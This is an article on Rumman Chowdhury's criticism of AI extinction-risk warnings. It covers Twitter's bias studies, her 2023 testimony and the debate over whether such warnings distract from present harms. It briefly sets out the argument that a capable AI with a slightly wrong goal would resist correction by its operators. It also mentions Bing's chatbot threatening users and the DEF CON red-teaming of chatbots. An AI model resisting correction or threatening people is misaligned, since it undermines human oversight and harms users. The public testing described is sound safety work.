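# Rumman Chowdhury's criticism of the focus on AI extinction risk

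## Chowdhury and the two camps before June 2023

Rumman Chowdhury is an American data scientist and social scientist who has worked on the harms of artificial intelligence at the consulting firm Accenture, at Twitter and at Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit she co-founded. Since 2023 she has argued that warnings of human extinction from AI misdirect public debate. She thinks they neglect the harm AI systems already do to people and obscure the responsibility of those who build and deploy the systems. She calls blaming a technology for human decisions "moral outsourcing". Many researchers disagree. They think existential risk from AI, meaning the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, is real enough to deserve attention now, and some of them doubt that concern about it takes anything away from other problems. The dispute is partly about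 what AI systems will be able to do and partly about how public attention works, and someone could agree with Chowdhury about only one of these.

### From Accenture to Humane Intelligence

Chowdhury, who holds a doctorate in political science, joined Accenture in 2017. According to her own biography, she was the firm's first managing director for responsible AI. Companies usually use "responsible AI" to mean AI ethics, the field that studies and tries to reduce harms from AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. She developed a "Fairness Tool", which examined the data going into an algorithm and showed whether a category such as race or gender might influence the outcome. According to a 2021 Tech Brew interview, *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, she left Accenture in November 2020 to found Parity, a start-up that helped companies audit their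 AI models, and Twitter hired the Parity team two months later.

At Twitter, Chowdhury directed the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, or META (unrelated to the company that owns Facebook). She told Tech Brew that the people responsible for a model first answered questions about it. The model was rated high, medium or low risk based on their answers, and the ethics team then worked with them to test it for the issues they had raised. She added that she would be disappointed in a job that consisted only of publishing papers, because academics can do that too, while a team inside a company can change the product.

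Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and Chowdhury lost her job in the November layoffs. She complained to Wired (2023) that people mistook ethics work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was "scientific work". In her Atlantic article *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside* (2023), she blamed unchecked power in the technology industry for harms she had seen first-hand.

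Humane Intelligence grew out of an idea Chowdhury had developed at Twitter, the "bias bounty", which rewards outsiders for finding bias in an AI system, much as software firms reward them for finding security holes. Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones* says the group launched in 2022 as Bias Buccaneers. It helped run a large public test of chatbots in August 2023. In 2025 Chowdhury stepped down as the nonprofit's chief executive and formed a public benefit corporation, also called Humane Intelligence. She was also the first United States Science Envoy for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Rumman Chowdhury*.

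### What the Twitter team measured

Two studies that Twitter published in 2021 illustrate what Chowdhury means by a harm that people can document. She did not co-author either, but she led the ethics team that worked on them. She also wrote the company's post about the first, as Saint-Vil (2021) reported in *Twitter reveals image-cropping algorithm was biased toward white people and women*.

That study concerned the machine-learning model that Twitter used from 2018 to crop pictures for previews. Engineers had trained the model on records of where people look in an image. It gave every region a "saliency" score, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In autumn 2020 users posted examples in which the crop kept a light-skinned face and cut out a dark-skinned one. A few examples could not establish a pattern, and Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes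 to come* reported that the company's own tests, with 200 trials for each pair of groups, had so far shown no racial or gender bias.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger test. They started from 4,073 photographs of celebrities with recorded gender and ethnicity, and kept four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups they drew one photograph at random from each, joined the two side by side, ran the model and noted which person the top-scoring point fell on. They did this 10,000 times per pair. Their standard was demographic parity, the idea that when the software must choose between two people it should cut out members of each group about equally often. In symbols, the model has a disparate impact on group *a* relative to group *b* if

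P(*a*) / P(*b*) ≤ 1 − ε,

where P(*a*) is the probability that the top point falls on the person from *a* when the picture shows one person from each group, P(*b*) is the same for *b*, and ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gave the results as distances from an even split. The crop favoured women over men by 8 percentage points and white people over Black people by 4. It favoured white women over Black women by 7 points and white men over Black men by 2. An 8-point distance means the crop landed on the woman about 58 times in 100, so the ratio in the formula is roughly 0.72.

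The racial gap was less robust than the gender gap. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph on its own and compared the scores afterwards, the gender gap remained, but the advantage of white men over Black men reversed and that of white women over Black women shrank. They also checked complaints that crops centred on women's bodies. No more than 3 in 100 pictures of either gender were cropped away from the head, and those crops fell on things like the number on a sports jersey.

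Yee and colleagues argued that a better-balanced model would not be enough. A rule that always takes the single highest score turns a tiny difference between two faces into an all-or-nothing choice, and a crop can misrepresent someone even when the group averages match. They recommended dropping the automatic crop and letting users choose. Twitter had begun testing uncropped previews in March 2021 and soon gave them to everyone, explaining that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people".

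The other study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), measured how Twitter's ranked home timeline affected the reach of politicians' tweets. When Twitter introduced that timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The study compared this control group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random sample of users who had the ranked feed. It defined amplification as how much more likely someone with the ranked feed is to encounter a given set of tweets, so 0% means no difference and 100% means double the reach. The study covered tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, posted from 1 April to 15 August 2020.

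In six of the seven countries the largest mainstream party of the right got more amplification than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives against 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour, and in Germany there was no significant difference. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones. (Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) credits Chowdhury and her team with running this experiment, but the control group dates from 2016 and the tweets from the year before she arrived.)

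It is less clear that this was a harm. An individual politician's party made no detectable difference to amplification. The gap appears only in a party's combined reach, which depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Twitter said in its post that the study showed what was happening but not why, and that amplification is a problem only if it comes from how the algorithm is built rather than how people use it. Within days, CSMaP's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) suggested that users send conservative politicians more hostile replies, which would lead a feed that ranks posts by expected engagement to show those politicians' posts to more people. The wider dispute has continued. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into alleged censorship of conservative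 voices, while other reports suggested that right-leaning accounts get more amplification.

The cropping case is a clearer example of what Chowdhury asks for than the political study, which got only as far as measuring a problem. In the cropping case, users complained about something specific, researchers could measure it, and the company could withdraw the system it had built.

### AI ethics and AI safety

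AI ethics grew out of findings like these, and Rolling Stone India traces part of that history. Safiya Noble, an information science scholar, searched Google for "Black girls", got racist pornography, and spent years on the research that became the book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies faces and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men. Gebru then co-led an ethics group at Google and lost that job in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Chowdhury publicly criticized Google's treatment of Gebru.

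AI safety has different origins. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, the phrase once covered practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, but it now refers to the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control. The field's central worry comes from older speculation about machines more intelligent than people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of its research is on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) compared the two research programmes. Ethics teams concentrated on privacy and on biased results, such as a lender's system that gives a woman a lower credit limit than a man with the same qualifications.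 Alignment teams expected current methods of training and oversight to work less and less well as systems grew more powerful.

By 2022 the two fields were, in Piper's words, "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other", though nothing in these two descriptions makes them rivals, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, writing in 2024, call them overlapping communities. Ethics researchers thought that alignment researchers were ignoring real problems for the sake of imaginary ones. Alignment researchers put a harm that could end human history above harms that could not, which could easily sound like contempt to someone who had spent a decade documenting wrongful arrests and skewed hiring tools. The Gebru affair added a grievance about who had supported whom. Gebru told Rolling Stone that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and then a colleague at Google, was nowhere to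 be seen when she lost her job. Hinton replied that he and Gebru had no dealings at Google, and that colleagues he trusted held conflicting views of the matter.

### The case for existential risk

The argument that Chowdhury would later criticise starts from the forecast that AI systems will become more capable than people at most kinds of mental work. The reasons given are that companies are spending heavily to build such systems and that there is no known reason for progress to stop at the human level. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini begins his version of the argument with this forecast in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*. Carlini had once dismissed worries about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He now says that he was right for the wrong reason, since the model was just too incompetent to do damage, and that the people who worried about its successors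 had the better argument.

The argument for catastrophe needs a claim about goals as well as the forecast. Developers train a modern system by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well, instead of writing down its goals, and many different goals would produce the same good scores. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims at high ratings can look identical throughout training, then behave differently in situations that the training did not cover. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would tend to pick plans that prevent people from correcting it, even if it had no malice or consciousness.

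The risk is existential because there may be no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a system that can outmanoeuvre its operators could stop them from repairing it. Piper argued in 2022 that existing systems were safe largely because they understood little of the world and had few connections to weapons, factories and other sources of power. Piper also argued that teams were removing both limits without a good way to audit the systems or understand their goals.

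Twitter began using its image-cropping model in 2018, learned from users in 2020 that something was wrong, and withdrew it in 2021. The extinction argument is about systems that could not be withdrawn after their faults appeared. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that her wish for the industry was to identify harms "before they even happen", so she did not object to foresight as such. The disagreement is over which harms there is good enough reason to foresee. A critic who thinks the argument's conclusion is false, and not merely bad for public debate, has to reject its forecast, its claim about goals or its claim that nobody could undo the mistake.

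### Spring 2023

Until 2023 all this was mostly a quarrel among specialists. Three events in about ten weeks put it in the headlines.

In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, whose takeover had ended Chowdhury's team about four months earlier. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign. Some observers suspected that Musk wanted time for a rival laboratory of his own to catch up. According to Bristow and colleagues, the most deeply felt objections came from researchers working on AI's risks to society, who argued that the letter gave too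 much weight to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

On 2 May The New York Times put Hinton's warnings about the technology he had helped to create on its front page. Asked on CNN about Gebru's concerns, Hinton said that they "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He maintained this view when Rolling Stone India asked him again, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent action.

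On 30 May more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Complying with the March letter would have meant giving up six months of work, and the heads of the largest companies did not sign it. The May statement named no policy, deadline or mechanism by which extinction might come about, so a chief executive could sign it and continue building AI. Journalists began calling the people behind such warnings "AI doomers", an informal and often dismissive name.

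Chowdhury called for global oversight of AI that spring. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where she was a fellow, lists an article she wrote for Wired on 11 April, headlined "AI Desperately Needs Global Oversight". It also lists a Guardian interview with her about accountability, dated 29 May, the day before the extinction statement came out.

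## June to December 2023: Chowdhury's arguments against extinction warnings

On 14 June 2023, about two weeks after the extinction statement came out, Chowdhury responded with an op-ed in The Hill, *Artificial intelligence doesn't have to be inhumane*, written with Sue Hendrickson, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center. They began with "AI doomers" who warn of extinction, of AI setting off nuclear weapons and of supervillains planning disasters, and dismissed these warnings with the sentence "But life isn't a movie." Over the next six months, Chowdhury testified twice before the US House of Representatives and gave several interviews in which she developed the same themes.

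### How far she went

Chowdhury did not call extinction impossible in the op-ed or in either testimony, and she put no probability on it. Her argument to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 22 June was mostly about timing. (The written copy of her testimony is misdated 22 July.) Rich McCormick, a Georgia congressman, brought up *Terminator* and asked what guardrails would keep people safe from systems that outthink them. According to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Chowdhury replied that "we are very, very far from these things". She pointed instead to people of colour who had missed out on kidney transplants because of a faulty algorithm, and said of such harms, "We can't even figure out how to fix these now." Someone worried about extinction could reply that if developers cannot correct a transplant algorithm, there is little reason to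 expect them to correct something far more capable.

Chowdhury rejected these warnings most strongly on 6 December, before a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee. Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania congresswoman, described "AI existentialism" as the fear that AI will become fully autonomous or even sentient. Lee asked whether concerns about that, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work), were well-founded. Chowdhury answered, "In short, no" (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Policy on AI*, 2024). She said the well-founded concerns were about discrimination by unmonitored systems in areas such as surveillance, criminal justice and health care.

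Chowdhury told Congress that these fears lack a good basis. But Lee had asked about autonomy and sentience, and the case for existential risk does not depend on machines being sentient. She also left room for dangers that have not appeared yet. In *White House Policy on AI*, her written testimony for the same hearing, she asked that the new US AI Safety Institute study bias and societal impact "as well as broader considerations of future risks".

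She did not use the word "distraction" in the op-ed or in either testimony, though she came close when she told McCormick what people "should be focusing on". The blunter claim that "fantasy fears" about AI are obscuring present abuses comes from the Observer's headline on a column by Kenan Malik, which he reposted as *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (Malik, 2023).

In 2023, Chowdhury disputed the forecast that AI will overtake people at most mental work more directly than any other claim in the case for existential risk. In a POLITICO interview that July, *5 questions for Rumman Chowdhury* (Chatterjee, 2023), she called language models "way overhyped" and compared the excitement to the chatbot craze of 2017. In the op-ed, she and Hendrickson described AGI as a "far-fetched" goal. Samuel Hammond, an economist who testified beside her in December, told the subcommittee that forecasts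 put AGI as early as 2026, and he worried that official standards would be out of date almost as soon as they were written. Language models have since improved far more than her comparison with 2017 suggested, so this part of her case is weaker now than when she made it, though her other arguments depend on it less.

### Growth at any cost

Chowdhury and Hendrickson described their own worst case, a "technocentric world" that puts growth and optimisation ahead of human flourishing. They wrote that companies use AI to serve goals such as engagement and speed, and already accept harm to people in pursuit of those goals. They cited workers who urinate in bottles to meet the time limits that monitoring software enforces, employers who used algorithms to fire Army veterans by automated email, and content moderators in the Philippines, India and Africa who earn less than $2 an hour and risk post-traumatic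 stress. They concluded that the worst-case scenario "isn't about AI at all" and comes from people who put growth above everything else.

Chowdhury told TIME that her biggest concern about how people were adopting AI was the concentration of power and wealth in fewer hands. In a Guardian interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *'I do not think ethical surveillance can exist'* (2023), she said that few people are fundamentally good or bad and that most "just operate on incentive structures". On this view, preventing harm requires changing what companies gain and lose by causing it.

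The examples support the premise that companies accept harm, but they do not show that the technocentric world is the worst outcome. People who are overworked and under constant surveillance can still vote, strike and sue, and some of their descendants may live better, none of which is possible after extinction. To treat extinction as the lesser concern, Chowdhury and Hendrickson would have to show that it is extremely unlikely, and on that point they offered only the line about movies.

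People who fear extinction can also accept everything Chowdhury says about growth, because reckless growth is part of their own argument. They expect competing companies to build systems that nobody can reliably control, and to release them because a rival might do so first. A company that will not pay for toilet breaks is unlikely to pay for months of safety testing. If Chowdhury is right about incentives, there is more reason to worry about existential risk.

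The two worries can still lead to different laws. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, testified alongside Chowdhury in June. He proposed that developers assess risks before training very large models, and that companies report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. He also wanted research into controls built into AI chips that would block the training of large models without safeguards. Those measures would restrain the same companies Chowdhury wants to restrain, but they would not help warehouse workers, and limits on workplace monitoring would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

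### Moral outsourcing

Chowdhury coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" several years before the op-ed. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out she later explained why she thinks the wording matters. If people say that "AI did X", they picture something bigger and smarter than themselves that has descended on them. If they name the builders, they can reply, "you built a thing that was broken and flawed". In 2023 she applied this to talk of extinction. The argument has four steps:

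1. People decide to build, train, sell and use every AI system.
2. A sentence such as "AI will destroy us" names the system and leaves those people out.
3. Once the people are out of the picture, the public tends to treat what the system does as neutral and inevitable, and stops asking who should answer for it.
4. So warnings that AI will destroy humanity, like promises that AI will save it, shield the people who make AI from blame.

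Rolling Stone India reported a case that illustrates her point. In 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false facial-recognition match, and held her for 11 hours. The software identified the wrong woman, but the arrest also depended on human decisions, since someone chose to buy the software and officers chose to act on the match. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, and Woodruff sued for wrongful arrest.

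The obvious reply is that developers could be fully responsible for a system they cannot control, and more so if colleagues had warned them. An engineer who builds a bad dam is no less to blame for the flood because he cannot stop it once the wall gives way. Saying "these companies may kill everyone by building AI" instead of "AI may kill everyone" assigns blame better, but both can describe the same event, and the change in wording does not make that event any less likely.

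Chowdhury's own experience supports this reply. She told the Science Committee about her Twitter team's bias bounty for the image-cropping model. Outsiders discovered that adding a single dot to a photograph could change where the model cropped it, and that the model tended to cut out people in camouflage because they blended into the background. "We didn't know that," she said of both findings. Twitter was still responsible for the crop. When the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked her in an interview which uses of AI concerned her most (Duffy, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*), she named any "unmediated" use, in which a system decides something about a person's quality of life without meaningful human input. That is also a small-scale loss of human control, and she plainly does not think that describing it excuses anyone.

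At the June hearing, Jay Obernolte, a California congressman, disliked the phrase "trustworthy AI", which Chowdhury uses often, because it gives human qualities to what is "just a piece of software". Matheny answered that people trust a seatbelt or a car's brakes when these behave as predicted in many conditions. The case for existential risk can be made in equally plain terms, since it is also about whether a system will behave as its builders predicted.

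Step 3 is a claim about how audiences react, and Chowdhury and Hendrickson gave no evidence for it. The wording of the public warnings is mixed evidence. The May statement named nobody who might cause extinction, which suited the chief executives who signed it. The signatories of the March letter also believed in very large risks, but they addressed the laboratories creating those risks.

### Who gets to govern

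Chowdhury and Hendrickson used the word "technoexceptionalism" for the belief that AI's problems are unprecedented and that only the people who built it can say how to govern it. They thought this belief gives the builders unearned authority, since most technologists are "ill-equipped to wrestle with the ethical challenges" of their work. They argued that AI mostly amplifies existing inequalities and biases, so the people to consult are those with experience of those problems. When Chatterjee asked Chowdhury what had surprised her most that year, she said it was how "ahistorical" the technology industry could be, since very few of its problems were new.

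In December, Chowdhury gave Congress a good example from civil rights law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, a 1971 case about aptitude tests that kept people out of jobs, the Supreme Court allowed courts to find discrimination in a test's effects, whatever the employer had intended. Her written testimony set out the three parts of the modern approach: whether a practice falls disproportionately on people of one race, colour or national origin; if so, whether it has a substantial legitimate justification; and whether there is another way to reach the same goal with less discriminatory effect. This approach doesn't require knowing how a neural network works, and auditors already apply the idea to hiring software. She wanted the government to apply something similar before it adopts AI in high-risk settings.

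The example works because discrimination by software resembles discrimination by an aptitude test. It is harder to find an old law to cover a system that could outmanoeuvre its operators, so a person could agree with Chowdhury about hiring software and still think that some of AI's problems are new.

The fact that a problem is new also does not mean that its creators should be in charge of it. Chowdhury had proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Nuclear weapons were unprecedented too, and governments took that as a reason for outside inspection.

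Her worry about who benefits is better supported than her account of the history. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told the December hearing that fears about what powerful models can do had led some people to argue that only a few well-equipped companies should be licensed to develop them. He called this wrong because such licences would concentrate power and impede safety research. Chowdhury had been less critical of licensing in June, when she thought it might make sense above a certain scale of impact but that students should be free to experiment. A law justified by the risk of catastrophe has a serious fault if it ends up protecting the largest firms, whether or not the risk is real.

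### Who worries about extinction

In Rolling Stone India in August, Chowdhury said that people who fear extinction tend to be of a particular race, gender and income level, and that they "don't often suffer structural inequality" because they are wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to get out of it. She argued that people worry about what might happen to them, so this group thinks the biggest problem in the world is whether AI can "set off a nuclear weapon".

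This is plausible as an account of who sets priorities. People do overlook faults that never affect them. As a student, Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face, and on a later project the software detected her once she put on a white mask. Its makers had evidently not noticed the fault, or had not cared enough to fix it. If a narrow group decides which dangers get research money and hearings in Congress, it will probably leave some out.

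The argument is not evidence about whether the risk is real. Wealth protects people from eviction and bad hiring software but would not protect them from extinction, and someone who overlooks one danger can be right about another. The argument also does little to explain who worries about extinction. Chowdhury gave no figures, and in the same article Timnit Gebru recalled seeing four or five Black attendees at conferences of five to seven thousand people, which suggests that the whole field has a similar make-up. If AI researchers in general are mostly well-off white or Asian men, then so are the researchers who think extinction is nonsense, and demographics cannot explain why the two groups disagree. The same reasoning also applies to Chowdhury, whose career in AI ethics might lead her to rank its subject matter first.

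In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton answered a question about his earlier remarks on Gebru and did not address Chowdhury's point about demographics. He called bias and discrimination urgent, but ranked the possibility that AI will "replace us as the apex intelligence" above them as a threat to humanity. The article's writer described him as more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality", which overlooks his distinction between how serious a danger is and how urgent it is. But Hinton did not estimate how likely this replacement is, and without an estimate his ranking is no better supported than Chowdhury's.

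### A global body

Chowdhury instead wanted an independent global body. The op-ed proposed that it work with governments, civil society, researchers and companies to identify and address problems with AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, her written testimony for the June hearing, Chowdhury (2023) wrote that the body should deal only with the biggest cross-national problems and include governments, civil society and corporations. She also wrote that it should aim at human flourishing, design solutions rather than "simply admire the problem", and have some enforcement power where appropriate. She noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had signed the extinction statement, had called for something similar in May.

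She proposed deciding what such a body should handle by asking, "What is the climate change of AI?", meaning which problems cross borders and are too big for one company, country or group to solve. When Haley Stevens, a Michigan congresswoman, asked for examples, Chowdhury listed information integrity, the protection of democratic institutions, child sexual abuse material and radicalisation. She did not list loss of control over advanced AI, though it would easily pass her test if it is a real possibility, since no country could deal with it alone.

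The plan also fits poorly with her complaint about technoexceptionalism, because the companies would have seats on the body that oversees them. Much would depend on how many seats they had and on what "some degree of enforceability" meant in practice.

### Outside testing and DEF CON

Her other proposal was to let outsiders test AI systems. In "red teaming", as security researchers use the term, invited experts try to find flaws in an organisation's systems. She told the Science Committee that AI companies already did this, but in private, and that they decided what to tell the public. Uninvited testers ran legal risks. The Justice Department had softened its policy on charging researchers under the federal anti-hacking law, but companies could still sue, and state laws were often vaguer than the federal one. She asked for legal protection, public money to train auditors, and access to the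 models.

The access need not be very intrusive. Chowdhury told Duffy that she was interviewing people who evaluate models, and that most wanted a secure connection for querying a model, datasets to test it with, information on how people use it, and freedom to design their own measures. None had asked directly for the model's data or code, which companies and regulators tend to argue about.

In August 2023 Humane Intelligence helped run a public demonstration of the idea at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, with support from the White House. According to Rolling Stone India, thousands of people tested the language models of eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. They tried to manipulate the chatbots into causing harm, checked whether the chatbots would give away private information, and looked for biased answers. Chowdhury's priority was to bring in as diverse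 a group as possible, and the organisers had planned to include hundreds of community college students from around the country.

A test like this is good at finding faults that one person can provoke in a conversation and recognise immediately, such as a leaked address or a racist answer. Because the participants are trying to make the models fail, the share of attempts that succeed measures how easily a motivated person can break a model. This may be very different from how often an ordinary user runs into the problem.

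Testing a model through chatbot sessions would miss some of the harms that Chowdhury cares about most. Small statistical biases do not show up in single conversations. Even Twitter's first check of its cropping model was too small to find the gaps that a later study measured. A chatbot session also cannot show what happens when a hospital or an employer uses a model, or how much the content moderators earn.

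It would be poor evidence about existential risk as well. Few people at a convention could judge whether a model's advice on making a pathogen would work. The test could also miss a system whose wrong goals do not show in a short conversation. Red teaming can go further than it did at DEF CON. Matheny wanted specialists to red-team the largest models to see whether they would help with cyber and biological weapons. He also asked for research on how to design AI agents that keep to a set of values in all situations, which describes alignment.

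The timing of the tests also matters. The DEF CON participants tested finished models, and the method depends on a company being able to fix whatever they find. Matheny wanted the largest models tested before anyone released them openly, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back".

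## 2023 to 2025: do extinction warnings draw attention from present harms?

Chowdhury told Congress in 2023 what people should focus on. Other critics went further and argued that extinction warnings were already drawing attention, money or political effort away from present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people. Much of this distraction argument is easier to check than the rest of the dispute, because it concerns budgets, laws and public opinion.

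### Who made the argument

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging app, made this argument in May 2023, just after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, the interviewer asked whether people's fascination with humanlike machines was distracting them from threats such as climate change. Whittaker agreed, and said it was distracting them in particular from the handful of corporations that control the technology. A month later, according to the Malay Mail (2023), she recommended privacy laws and labour organising as the best ways to curb those companies. Her view is close to Chowdhury's complaint about moral outsourcing, since both think talk of a dangerous machine hides the people who own it. But Chowdhury mostly objected to how the warnings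 assign blame, while Whittaker said outright that they divert attention.

In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave the fullest account of how extinction warnings would draw attention from present harms, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema. They were three university researchers and a Google vice president. They pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so their attention concentrates on the same issues. For example, they said that limits on releasing AI models openly make sense for someone who fears an uncontrollable system, but could hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

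Richards and colleagues asked for less than their title suggests, since they objected only to making extinction risk a global priority and wanted some research on it to continue. They also claimed that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention cannot explain this difference, because an hour spent on hiring software is also an hour not spent on extinction. The claim would hold only if work on present harms also helped to prevent extinction, while work on extinction did nothing for present harms. Yet they conceded that some research on existential risk, such as detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, would bring immediate benefits.

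Critics of the industry made this argument, and so did Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere. He called debates about extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023).

Chowdhury's position was milder than any of these. In her December 2023 testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, she noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute had £100 million and asked for significant funding for NIST, the US standards agency that would house the American institute. She wanted a bigger budget that covered both bias and future risks. According to Meyer (2025), the British government had founded the institute she chose as a model mainly to deal with dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, with only a partial focus on misinformation and bias. In her written testimony to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in June of that year,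 she also recalled that headlines such as "Will AI end humanity?" were already appearing when Accenture gave her the job of building its responsible AI practice, so they evidently did not stop a large company from paying for work on present harms.

### What has to be true

The distraction argument succeeds only if attention, money or legislative time is limited and extinction warnings take a share of it. The argument also requires that, without the warnings, this share would go to present harms and do more good there.

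Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true. A subject that reaches the front pages may attract new hearings and new money, increasing the total supply of attention and funding. Politicians may mention extinction in speeches but spend their working hours on deepfakes. A donor who lost interest in extinction might give to malaria prevention instead, which wouldn't help people harmed by AI. And even if the warnings do draw some attention away from present harms, that attention might do more good when directed at extinction, if the risk is large enough.

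### Shared causes

Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, replied early on that society could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" while starting to address future catastrophes, PBS reported. Society could do both, but it may not be doing so.

Brauner and Chan (2023) gave a more detailed reply in August 2023, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They had helped to write the statement and collect signatures for it, and said that distraction was the most common objection they had heard. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers do not know how to make a system reliably do what they intend. For example, an American health system wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm used past spending to estimate need. Less had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against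 them. Alignment researchers worry about the same kind of mistake in far more capable systems.

Another common cause is competition without much accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority adopted AI risk profiles to be more efficient, wrongly accused families of fraud, and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty.

Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. Audits and human oversight could have helped the Dutch families, and Chowdhury had asked Congress for audits two months earlier. Monitoring for unusually large uses of computing power would probably not have helped them, since a tax authority's risk profiles need very little of it. Brauner and Chan accepted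 that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. They were answering the argument in general and did not mention Chowdhury. Their examples show that some policies serve both causes, but they don't show that governments and donors choose those policies.

### Attention and money after the spring of 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp checked the distraction argument against five kinds of evidence.

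In policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. The order and bills show that present harms stayed on the American agenda, but not how much more attention they would have had without the extinction warnings.

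The researcher then used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies, searches for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other estimates were too close to zero to mean much, but searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 (95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.02), which supports the critics. The method works only if no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so these estimates are weak evidence for either side.

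Advocates of AI ethics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, and Whittaker's count jumped. That is weak evidence too, because the quarrel may have attracted them.

The grants are more informative, though few. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timescale. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so the warnings may have come too late to affect some of these decisions.

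The last comparison, with environmentalism, was inconclusive. Rich countries have reduced air pollution while worrying about climate change, but they might have reduced it faster if they had worried less. Overall, the evidence makes it unlikely that interest in present harms collapsed in 2023, though it may have fallen modestly.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) drew on this evidence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, so their findings are not independent of it. Most of them are philosophers, and Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter. They reconstructed the argument from interviews and articles without attributing it to any one critic. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, helps companies steer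 discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. They asked whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

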